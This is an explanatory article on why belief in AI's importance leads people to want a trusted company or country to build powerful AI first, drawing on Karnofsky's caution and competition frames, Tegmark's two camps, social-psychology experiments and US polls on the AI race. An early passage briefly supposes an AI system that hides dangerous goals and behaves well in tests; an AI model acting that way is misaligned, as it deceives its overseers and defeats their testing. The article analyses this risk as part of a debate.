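# Wanting the right people to build powerful AI first: why belief in AI's importance leads to this preference, and what it risks

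## From "AI matters most" to "we should build it first"

In debates about artificial intelligence, in-group preference is the wish that one's own country, company or circle, or one that a person trusts, should build powerful AI first. Most people who hold this preference do so because they think AI will matter more than any other technology, and perhaps more than anything else that happens this century. The preference helped lead to the founding of several leading AI companies, and it is a recurring part of US policy towards China. Critics think it encourages a race that could harm everyone, including the winner. Defenders reply that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it should be somebody decent.

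In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tells a short story about how believing in AI's importance turns into wanting the right people to build it first. Someone wants a friend to care about the risks of AI and plans to argue that (a) AI could become tremendously powerful within our lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend takes in (a) but not (b), or at least not yet. He decides that the people or countries he favours must build powerful AI before anyone else, and starts working to speed them up.

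Part of the trouble is that (a) has to be taught before (b), because nobody worries about the careless construction of something they think trivial. The conversation may never get past (a). Karnofsky also thinks (a) is easier to understand. To grasp (b) in the sense he means, the friend would have to see how an AI system could come to harm the people who built it. That sounds like science fiction without an explanation of how a system might end up with dangerous goals, why it might hide them, and why good behaviour in tests might not rule them out.

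Warning someone only that AI is dangerous can have the same effect as (a), because, as Karnofsky points out, "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". The listener may conclude that his own side needs it. If whoever builds powerful AI will also control it, then (a) gives the friend a fair reason to care who builds it. But he has missed that the builder may not control it, and that haste makes losing control more likely.

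Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like this happen "in multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give specific examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He was well placed to see such cases, having spent years funding work on AI risk, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He worries most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, whose culture, as he sees it, focuses on staying ahead of other countries much more than on dangers that threaten every country at once. He does not go as far as those who think warnings about AI have done more harm than good by drawing money into the field, because he expects that almost nobody would understand the risks without the warnings.

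The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells a similar story about Elon Musk in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He says, in half a sentence, that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) alarmed Musk, who then turned to building such an AI himself and controlling as much of it as he could. Unlike the people in Karnofsky's story, Musk had encountered (b) as well as (a), because Bostrom's book is about the danger. If Goertzel is right, knowing about the danger does not always deter people from building powerful AI.

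### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions differ slightly, for example in whether they consider price. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of conversations about AI risk, asked about "human-level AI", meaning a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a human.

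Superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition comes from the organisers of an October 2025 public statement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Many people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work can also do AI research.

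Misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists human extinction from misaligned superintelligence among the risks of building superintelligence too early, along with geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. A country might hope that misuse and instability will hurt its rivals more than itself, but a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to spare the people who made it.

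In a race, each side speeds up because it fears that another will be first. People inside the frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, describe their own position this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, while each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure". Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk doing so alone, a problem Axios (2026) names in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma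 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky had named his story's two ways of thinking in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). There he asked what would make the arrival of AI that could automate scientific and technological progress go well or badly.

In the caution frame, the danger is that people build such AI too fast or too recklessly, so that everyone loses. Karnofsky ranks the possible outcomes. Misaligned AI is the worst. Next comes what he calls "adversarial technological maturity": rival countries or coalitions, each with AI that can copy itself without limit, expand as fast as they can to gain influence over the world. They may go to war, and one dictatorship may end up in permanent control of a large part of the future. A negotiated settlement among countries would be better than either. Best of all would be enough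 coordination to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want. If that ranking is right, time and trust are what the world needs most, and Karnofsky lists measures to match:

- building trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the conferences that brought scientists together to reduce the risk of war
- pushing back against hawkish foreign policy
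- discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research
- urging AI companies to think hard before they publish results or scale up their systems

In the competition frame, the main concern is who makes the decisions when powerful AI arrives. If it appears first in one country, that country's government may determine how the world handles a rapid succession of new technologies, and the people running the leading AI projects may also have unusual influence. Someone who thinks this way, and who feels able to judge which countries and organisations deserve trust, will want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries. They will also want to help and speed up the companies whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely.

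So the two frames lead to conflicting advice. Investing a billion dollars in a well-meaning AI company does good in the competition frame but harm in the caution frame. People focused on competition often favor speed and an adversarial foreign policy, while those focused on caution favor delay and cooperation. They don't always disagree, though. Karnofsky notes that someone who cares most about caution might still want one country to hurry now, to gain a lead long enough to slow down later and make its systems safe.

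He puts "serious weight on both frames" and is unsure which is more useful, though he fears that people will overrate competition by default. He thinks much depends on how hard it is to build AI that is not misaligned, which researchers call the alignment problem. People who think the problem is extremely hard tend to favour caution, while those who think it is easy, or a confused idea, tend to focus on who will build powerful AI first. Experts disagreed widely when he wrote. An informal survey was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

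### Patriotism, profit and fear

Other motives lead people to speed up AI development, and they are easy to confuse with in-group preference. Karnofsky aims for the best result for the whole world, and he contrasts this with two aims he finds more common, making money and keeping one's home country ahead in AI research. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would satisfy each.

A patriot can want his country to lead in AI, just as he wants it to lead in shipbuilding or medals, without believing that AI will decide the future. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump wanted America to race ahead and warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). In-group preference adds the belief that the whole world will be better off if a particular group builds powerful AI first. That group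 need not be one's own nation, since a European may hope that a particular Californian company wins.

A company can race to build AI for profit without any theory about who deserves to hold power. Such a company would accept second place if second place were more profitable. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. His example is Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a possible market worth 30 trillion dollars.

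Another possible motive is fear of a particular rival. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that authoritarian governments might build AI models "more powerful than those built by the US" (Willison, 2026). Someone moved only by that fear would be satisfied as long as the rival failed, even if another group built powerful AI or nobody did. Someone with an in-group preference would be satisfied only if their own side built it.

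In practice the motives mix, often within the same person. Around the time of that warning, Amodei also signed "Pacing the Frontier". A founder who sincerely believes that he is the safest person to build AGI will usually find that being first is also profitable, which makes it hard for outsiders, and perhaps for him, to tell which belief motivates him.

### Tegmark's two camps

Karnofsky's friend is a newcomer. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that people who had worked on AI safety for years were dividing along a similar line. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted his text in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reason how to do the most good; many of its members work on AI risk.)

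People in Tegmark's Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China, the lack of regulation, or "Moloch", a nickname for competitive pressure that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. They conclude that their own in-group, their company or country, should build it first. People in Camp B oppose racing to superintelligence at all because they expect it to end in uncontrollable machines, tyranny, the loss of human power, or extinction. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those governments apply to medicines and aircraft.

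Tegmark's evidence is a pair of public statements. Members of both camps, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the first, a 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction. The second, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025). Tegmark says he invited the head of every US frontier company to sign, and none did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people had other reasons not to sign. The policy writer Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that nobody would enjoy signing any workable version of it. Tegmark also mentions an employee of a top company who would have signed but feared for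 his career.

It also doesn't show how many people belong in Camp A. The member who reposted the text concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism was there. A reply cited a poll of the forum's users, in which only 5% of 39 voters (about two people) wanted to accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory. About 60% wanted AGI never to be built or wanted a pause, either now or after some trigger, and another 31% wanted other regulation. The member answered that the poll had missed the large donors and big organisations, which have the money and influence. Even for everyone else, 39 votes are too few to settle the question.

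Many of the replies on LessWrong, the forum where Tegmark first posted, were about his question rather than his answer. Several readers complained that asking people which side they are on helps turn a spread of opinions into two hostile groups. One pointed to climate change in the United States, where doubt grew despite mounting evidence because the subject had become a matter of identity. Another thought the comparison relied too heavily on American party politics. Others defended Tegmark, arguing that the conflict already existed and that if one policy will kill everyone and the other will not, being polite about the difference helps nobody.

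Other readers did not see themselves in either camp. One wanted to push for global coordination while also investing in safety in case the race continues, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Tegmark's scheme leaves out this common position. Another had once believed in building AI "before someone evil" but gave up the idea after realising how hard alignment is. This matches Karnofsky's story, except that (b) came later. Justen also describes vast disagreement within AI safety in *A guide to the AI tribes*.

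The most developed reply described two plans instead of camps. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build superintelligence later, when people know how to do it safely. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. Someone can work on one plan and be glad that others work on the other. Since far more money goes to Plan 2, the author argued, even people who have more hope for Plan 2 may do more good by supporting Plan 1. A later example of Plan 1 came in July 2026, when the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", and sharing power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

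This account is more favorable to Tegmark's Camp A, and I think it more accurately describes the daily work of most safety researchers there, but it also has a gap.

The plans sort people by what they work on, so they don't capture in-group preference, which is about whom people want to win. The author therefore adds a type for people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Such people mix with sincere supporters of Plan 2, who then grow reluctant to back Plan 1 in public. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to tell the two groups apart. One participant said the Plan 2 supporters he or she had talked to seemed sincere and were not convinced even by the whole case that alignment is difficult. Another objected that the plans do interfere with each other, because seeing many experts work on Plan 2 suggests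 to the public that the risk is manageable.

Supporters of the 2025 Superintelligence Statement sought signatures from people with mixed views. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* pointed out that signatories could attach a 600-character explanation to their names. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that the statement differed little from remarks by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei that they would slow down if they could, or wished for more time. It also questioned their sincerity, because their certainty that coordination could never happen seemed rather convenient.

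By the summer of 2026 some of them were asking for coordination. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed it, as did Dean Ball, who was by then at OpenAI. In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The letter's signatories want the means to slow down if the need arises, which is less than the prohibition that signatories of the 2025 statement want. A person can sign the letter while hoping that his own company will be ahead when the slowdown starts.

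## Why the preference comes easily

When Karnofsky named the two frames in 2021, he feared that many people would drift towards competition for reasons he did not think were good ones. On Cold Takes he gave five:

- People get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about saving everyone from a disaster that comes from haste or sloppy design.
- They are too confident about who the good guys are.
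- Speeding up a favourite company or country is lucrative and exciting, while arguing for caution is much less so.
- They can feel in their gut the fear of falling behind a frightening rival. Spoiling the long-run future by rushing is too abstract for that.
- Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. Listeners picture the Terminator and never get as far as the detailed argument.

He presents these as impressions and offers no evidence for them. Social psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying how people treat their own group and other groups, and some of their experiments are relevant to his list. None of these researchers studied people who believe AI will matter more than anything else. Their participants were mostly schoolboys, undergraduates and paid online volunteers, who divided small sums of money or rated themselves on lists of adjectives. Such experiments can show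 that a tendency is common, but they don't establish that it influences a founder or a defence minister.

### Taking sides over nothing

Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own group. His first experiment involved 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*. The boys guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, and the experimenters told each one privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but assigned these labels at random. In another version, the experimenters grouped the boys by their supposed preference for one of two painters, Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups. He could not give himself anything, had no quarrel with the other group, and did not know who else was in his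 own.

The boys favoured their own group anyway, as Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). Some even accepted less for their own group to beat the other by more. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, gives the example of choosing 11 points for one's own group and 9 for the other when 12 and 11 were available. This choice fits the competition frame on a small scale, because it leaves both groups with less but puts one further ahead. Otten adds that a concern for fairness also strongly guided the boys' choices.

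Later researchers have repeated the result many times. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found it in all 20 countries they studied, though its strength varied between societies. An earlier comparison had found more bias among Americans than among Japanese. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also summarise a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of four decades of these experiments, which found that people discriminated more when researchers first primed them with loyalty or competition, or led them to see the other group as immoral, and less when researchers stressed equality. This fits Karnofsky's point about good guys and bad guys, because a bare label is enough to produce some favouritism and a story about a wicked rival produces more.

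Otten reports that a group label alone no longer reliably influences participants when they hand out punishments instead of rewards. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic experiments, points out that Tajfel's participants could not go by merit, need or past dealings, as people normally do, and may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Someone choosing between two AI companies can consider much more than a shared taste for Klee's paintings.

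The best guide to the size of the effect is a meta-analysis, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), which pooled the results of many experiments on whether people will give something up to help others. People cooperated more with members of their own group. The difference was d = 0.32, meaning that the two averages were 0.32 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If we pick at random one person dealing with a member of his own group and another dealing with an outsider, the first will be more cooperative about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

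The figure fell to 0.19 in games where one person gives and the other receives, and rose to 0.42 in games where each player's result depends on what the other does. A race to build AI is of the second kind. Even so, 0.42 is a modest effect, and plenty of people treat outsiders as well as they treat members of their own group.

A different experiment comes closer to testing Karnofsky's claim that a contest is more stirring than a shared problem. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) had people decide whether to contribute to their own group at a personal cost. Some played in a single group with no opponent. Others faced the same incentives within their group, but whatever their group gained came at the expense of a second group. People contributed roughly twice as much when they had a rival. The comparison is imperfect, because players without a rival were working towards a modest gain, while Karnofsky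 has in mind avoiding a catastrophe. Still, the rivalry made people more generous towards their own side and made the overall outcome more destructive, which is close to what he worries about.

### Loyalty without hatred

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game to test whether people want to be first because they dislike the other side. Each player belongs to a small group and can keep his money or pay it into either of two pools. Both pools help his own group equally, but the first also takes money away from the other group. Only someone who wants to hurt the other group, or to be ahead of it, has a reason to prefer the first pool.

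Players who contributed mostly chose the harmless pool. Balliet and colleagues, drawing on much more evidence, also concluded that people discriminate because they favour their own group, and that hostility to outsiders adds little. So a person can want an American company to build powerful AI before a Chinese one without wishing anybody in China ill.

A race, however, may offer no harmless pool. If the prize is being first, anything that moves one side forward sets the other back, so a person without malice does as much damage as a person full of it. When groups played a later version of the game repeatedly, adding the harmless pool significantly reduced conflict between them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to give people a way to be loyal to their own side without threatening the other.

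Hostility can also matter more between real groups than between groups created in a laboratory. Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the same kind of game with football fans and supporters of political parties, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. Hostility affected people's choices when they could express it by withholding help, especially between groups that strongly disliked each other. People were less willing to actively harm the other side. An AI company can similarly withhold help by keeping to itself a method it discovers for making its systems safer.

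### Who the good guys are

Karnofsky's suspicion that people are too sure of their own side's virtue has the strongest support, although the best evidence is about individuals. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on thirty traits. The main analysis covers 270 participants. They rated themselves 6.1 on average for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3.

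Part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person may be reasonable. People know themselves better than they know strangers, and it makes sense to rate someone they are unsure about near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay calculated how large a gap this caution could justify. They measured how closely each participant's self-ratings resembled other participants' self-ratings, then used that to calculate how the participant should have rated himself, given his ratings of the average person. They counted the rest of the gap as irrational.

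Caution explained the whole gap for traits such as warmth and friendliness, but less than a tenth of it for moral traits. The irrational part was very large (d = 1.11), though not strictly comparable with the figures for cooperation because it compares each person with themselves. Of the 270 participants, 243 (90%) inflated their own morality in this way. Nearly everyone reported being honest and fair but failed to notice that other people would say the same.

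Tappin and McKay did not test whether people who feel morally superior behave better or worse. They also mention that the illusion could be useful, because trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than doubting an honest one, so it may be safer to think a little too badly of strangers. They compared a person with the average person, whereas Karnofsky is talking about countries and companies.

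Several studies in Otten's review suggest that people who join a new group assume it shares their own good qualities. If so, someone who overrates his own honesty will overrate his colleagues' honesty too. Otten also describes an experiment by MacDonald and colleagues, who put pre-school children into arbitrary groups and showed them videos of two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and one wrongly. The children normally trusted the person who had been right more, but not when that person belonged to the other group and the one who had been wrong belonged to their own.

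There is reason to expect overconfidence among adults choosing an AI company too, though they presumably have better judgement than four-year-olds. If the founders of five rival companies each believe that their own is the most trustworthy, at least four of them are wrong.

### Fear of falling behind

Groups often compete more aggressively than individuals do. Psychologists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in similar games and found that groups generally competed more. The difference was larger when members decided together and when the conflict of interest was severe, conditions that seem to fit a cabinet meeting or a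 boardroom. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent repay cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition.

In a newer experiment, Wildschut and Insko (2025), *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, had 398 students at the University of Southampton play a single round. Some believed they were playing one other student, while others believed they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. Of those in groups, 74% chose to compete, compared with 63% of the individuals. The difference was only just statistically significant, and most of the students were young women who never met their supposed group.

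The students also gave their reasons. Those in groups distrusted the other side more, as Karnofsky would expect, but the wish to earn more than the other side matched the pattern of competitive choices more closely than distrust did. Players with more control over the payoffs competed more often than weaker players, 80% against 65%, and they too cared more about winning. Control over payoffs is different from a lead in technology, but the result doesn't support the expectation that a front runner will relax. It also suggests that people may race because they like to win as well as because they fear losing, and that Karnofsky's list underrates the first motive.

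Fear of one's own side can matter as much as fear of the other side. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) put 236 female students in cubicles and let each talk to her opponent by video for a minute before choosing whether to compete. They told half the students that they would later discuss their choices with the people on their own side of the room. Among students who expected this discussion, half the choices in groups were competitive, compared with 14% among individuals. When choices stayed private, the figures were 26% and 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Group members also tended to think their teammates wanted them to compete.

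Most people who make decisions about AI must answer to others on their own side, such as voters, shareholders, generals or staff. An official who privately favours an agreement with a rival may still take a hard line because he thinks his colleagues expect it. This could help explain why Karnofsky worries most about national security circles, where looking soft on a rival is a serious matter.

There is also some physical evidence of fear. Otten cites Scheepers and colleagues, who found bodily signs of threat in people when an arbitrary group they had just joined risked losing status. She also cites Dunham, who found that people more readily saw anger in the faces of an arbitrary out-group. So the gut reaction to a rival seems real. But neither Dunham nor Scheepers and colleagues compared it with the reaction to an abstract accident. That comparison is central to Karnofsky's point, which therefore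 remains plausible but untested.

### Money and science fiction

The pull of money and excitement is harder to study, because psychologists can't reproduce stakes as large as a billion-dollar company in an experiment. The closest experiment in Otten's review, by Harvey and Bourhis, used Monopoly money. When participants could pay themselves, they kept the largest share, but they still favoured their own group over the other when dividing the rest.

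Being in a group may also make self-interest easier to excuse. One of several explanations Wildschut and Insko list for why groups compete more is that members can justify a selfish choice as concern for their fellow members. Even people prone to guilt, who compete less than others when they act for themselves, were found in earlier experiments to compete more on behalf of a group when something reminded them of its welfare. If that carries over to AI, a company full of conscientious people who constantly discuss their duty to humanity could race harder than a less conscientious company, depending on whether they thought of humanity or the company as their group.

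Nobody appears to have tested whether people lean towards competition because the idea of an AI turning on its makers sounds like science fiction. Even those who want that risk taken seriously disagree about whether to compare it to the Terminator. In his later post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky notes that films have made the idea familiar, perhaps too familiar, and that people balk at it. He also links to the journalist Matt Yglesias, who argues for embracing the comparison.

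However strong this reason was in 2021, it explains the preference better among newcomers than among the people running the companies. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 warning about extinction, so they evidently didn't dismiss the risk as science fiction, yet they kept building AI.

### Who acts on the belief

Karnofsky's reasons are all psychological, but there is another explanation that doesn't depend on bias. Suppose a hundred people become convinced that AI will matter more than anything else, and ten of them want their own side to build it first. Those ten can raise money, hire staff and get press coverage. The other ninety, who want to wait or to slow everyone down, have fewer jobs to apply for and nothing to sell to investors. An outsider looking at the people who had done most about AI would mainly see the ten, and might well conclude that belief in AI's importance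 makes people want to win.

Karnofsky thinks money attracts people to the competition frame. In the selection explanation, money only determines whose opinions have a company behind them, without changing anyone's mind. Selection could also continue inside the companies if employees who lose faith in being first are more likely to leave than those who keep it.

The small Effective Altruism Forum poll fits this account, if its critic was right that it missed the people with money and influence. Selection could also have affected Karnofsky's own observations, because a friend who hears about AI and rushes off to build it is easier to remember than one who goes back to his old job.

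Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. Someone who believes in selection can cite him as a person whose concern about AI led to a job at a frontier company. But he is only one case, he took both frames seriously, and people can also join such companies to make them more careful.

### Perhaps they are simply right

The remaining explanation is that people have reasoned their way to preferring their own side. If AI will give its builders great power, and the likely rivals would use that power worse, it makes sense to want the better side to be first, though those premises may or may not be true. Even if the preference comes from bias, it could still be correct, since a patriot's country may happen to be the more decent one.

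Some laboratory evidence fits this view. Balliet and colleagues found that people favoured their own group more when both players knew they shared it than when only one did. An expectation that favours will be returned would explain this better than mere fondness, which should not depend on what the other person knows. Such an expectation may be perfectly sensible. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of economic games, focuses on whether people care more about their own group or just expect its members to behave better. The review concludes that researchers do not yet know how much each contributes.

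Other evidence is less supportive. If groups compete because they have good reason to distrust their rivals, they should compete less against a more trustworthy rival. Insko, Kirchner and colleagues tested this in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, using a prisoner's dilemma with a third option besides cooperating and competing. A more trustworthy opponent changed how much people cooperated but had no significant effect on how much they competed, whether they played as groups or as individuals. Some people seem to treat a trustworthy opponent as easy to beat.

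Karnofsky is wary of the inference for a different reason. He thinks a supporter of competition must answer, among other questions, which governments are least likely to use AI to entrench one group's dominance. "Unfortunately, I can't say there are any that I feel great about here," he writes.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could test Karnofsky's story directly. Researchers would tell one group that AI may soon become very powerful, tell a second group the same thing and explain how AI could escape its makers' control, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups who should build powerful AI and how fast. If Karnofsky is right, the first message alone should strengthen people's wish for their own side to be first, even among those who will never make money from AI, and the fuller message should weaken that wish.

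The same experiment could separate favouritism from sound inference. It would describe an imaginary AI developer with a fixed record of keeping or breaking promises, and vary only whether the developer is domestic or foreign. People who reason from evidence should respond mainly to the record, while people who favour their own group should forgive a domestic developer for things they would hold against a foreign one. But people in two countries may want different things from the future, and each side may correctly judge the other's victory to be worse by its own standards. Researchers would therefore do better to ask about qualities that both sides value, such as honesty.

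Testing for selection would require surveying a large number of people when they first become interested in AI, and again years later, after some have joined frontier companies and most have not. If the future employees already wanted their side to win and the rest never did, selection explains much of the preference that outsiders see among employees. If the employees came to want this only after they were hired, the job is the likelier cause.

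People who move between frontier companies would be especially informative. They know both places well, and their pay and prestige may hardly change. A researcher could ask them before and after the move which company should reach AGI first and, if their answer changed, what they had learned in between that would justify the change.

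## Who wants their own country to lead

Pollsters rarely survey founders and defence ministers, but they have asked the American public about AI many times. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June on how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Of these, 43% answered extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important.

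Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leading extremely or very important, by 54% to 34% (Pew includes people who lean towards each party). The gap by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30, more of whom (36%) thought leading unimportant. Men cared more than women, and graduates more than people without a degree.

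Many of these people may have thought the United States needed to catch up with China. Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure.

Pew's question can't distinguish in-group preference from ordinary patriotism, and people can say yes without accepting any tradeoff. Other pollsters have asked what people would give up.

### When leading has a price

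In late September 2026, the AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Most Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so they did not have to choose between them.

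Several other pollsters did make people choose between safety and speed, or at least mentioned that safety rules could slow development. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Gallup asked a similar question about government safety rules. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, registered voters chose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. Politico's question, which appears in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), was blunter. People chose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards.

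| Poll | What the cautious choice might cost | Cautious | Not cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025, registered voters | A rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| *Poll*, May 2026, Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement | China develops AI faster | 42% | 42% |

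The last row covers only Trump's most committed supporters, so the drop from 86% to 42% can't be attributed entirely to the mention of China. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safety on the same question.

The polling firm Change Research put the trade-off to a broader sample of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. But in the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and that most pick safety when they can't have both.

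A Politico poll from September 2026 weakens that conclusion. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, many respondents had evidently taken in the danger and still didn't want to fall behind.

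They may have had a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears that the wrong people will use AI has some reason to want people they trust to get it first. Pollsters who ask only whether AI is dangerous will group that person with people who think nobody could control it.

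### How the question shapes the answer

Some of the most quoted figures come from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that does its own polling. Time magazine reported one of its polls in 2024 and described the institute as advocating caution. In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option involved withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could choose it purely out of hostility to China.

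The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a newer poll of 1,007 likely voters. In one question, 69% said the government should focus on "AI safety review" and 19% said "AI opportunity". The description of safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the description of opportunity mentioned only helping American companies develop AI quickly. The introduction to the question mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the opportunity option did not. A group that wanted a different result could have described the dangers of losing to China in the same detail.

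Asked to choose between two goals for AI policy, 71% of the same voters preferred keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of another 1,023 likely voters, polled a week later, put keeping AI from adversaries first. A campaigner for caution and a campaigner for American dominance could therefore each cite a figure of about 70% from the June questionnaire. The answers are compatible because neither question required voters to choose between safety and advantage.

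Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's also depends heavily on the alternative. Among the voters the institute polled, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures. The 63% is therefore not the share of Americans who want to stop.

To its credit, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about government oversight and reports support ranging from 59% to 78%. Many of its questions include an argument from opponents. Its respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, a weaker method than AP-NORC's random recruitment, though the institute weighted the answers to match the electorate.

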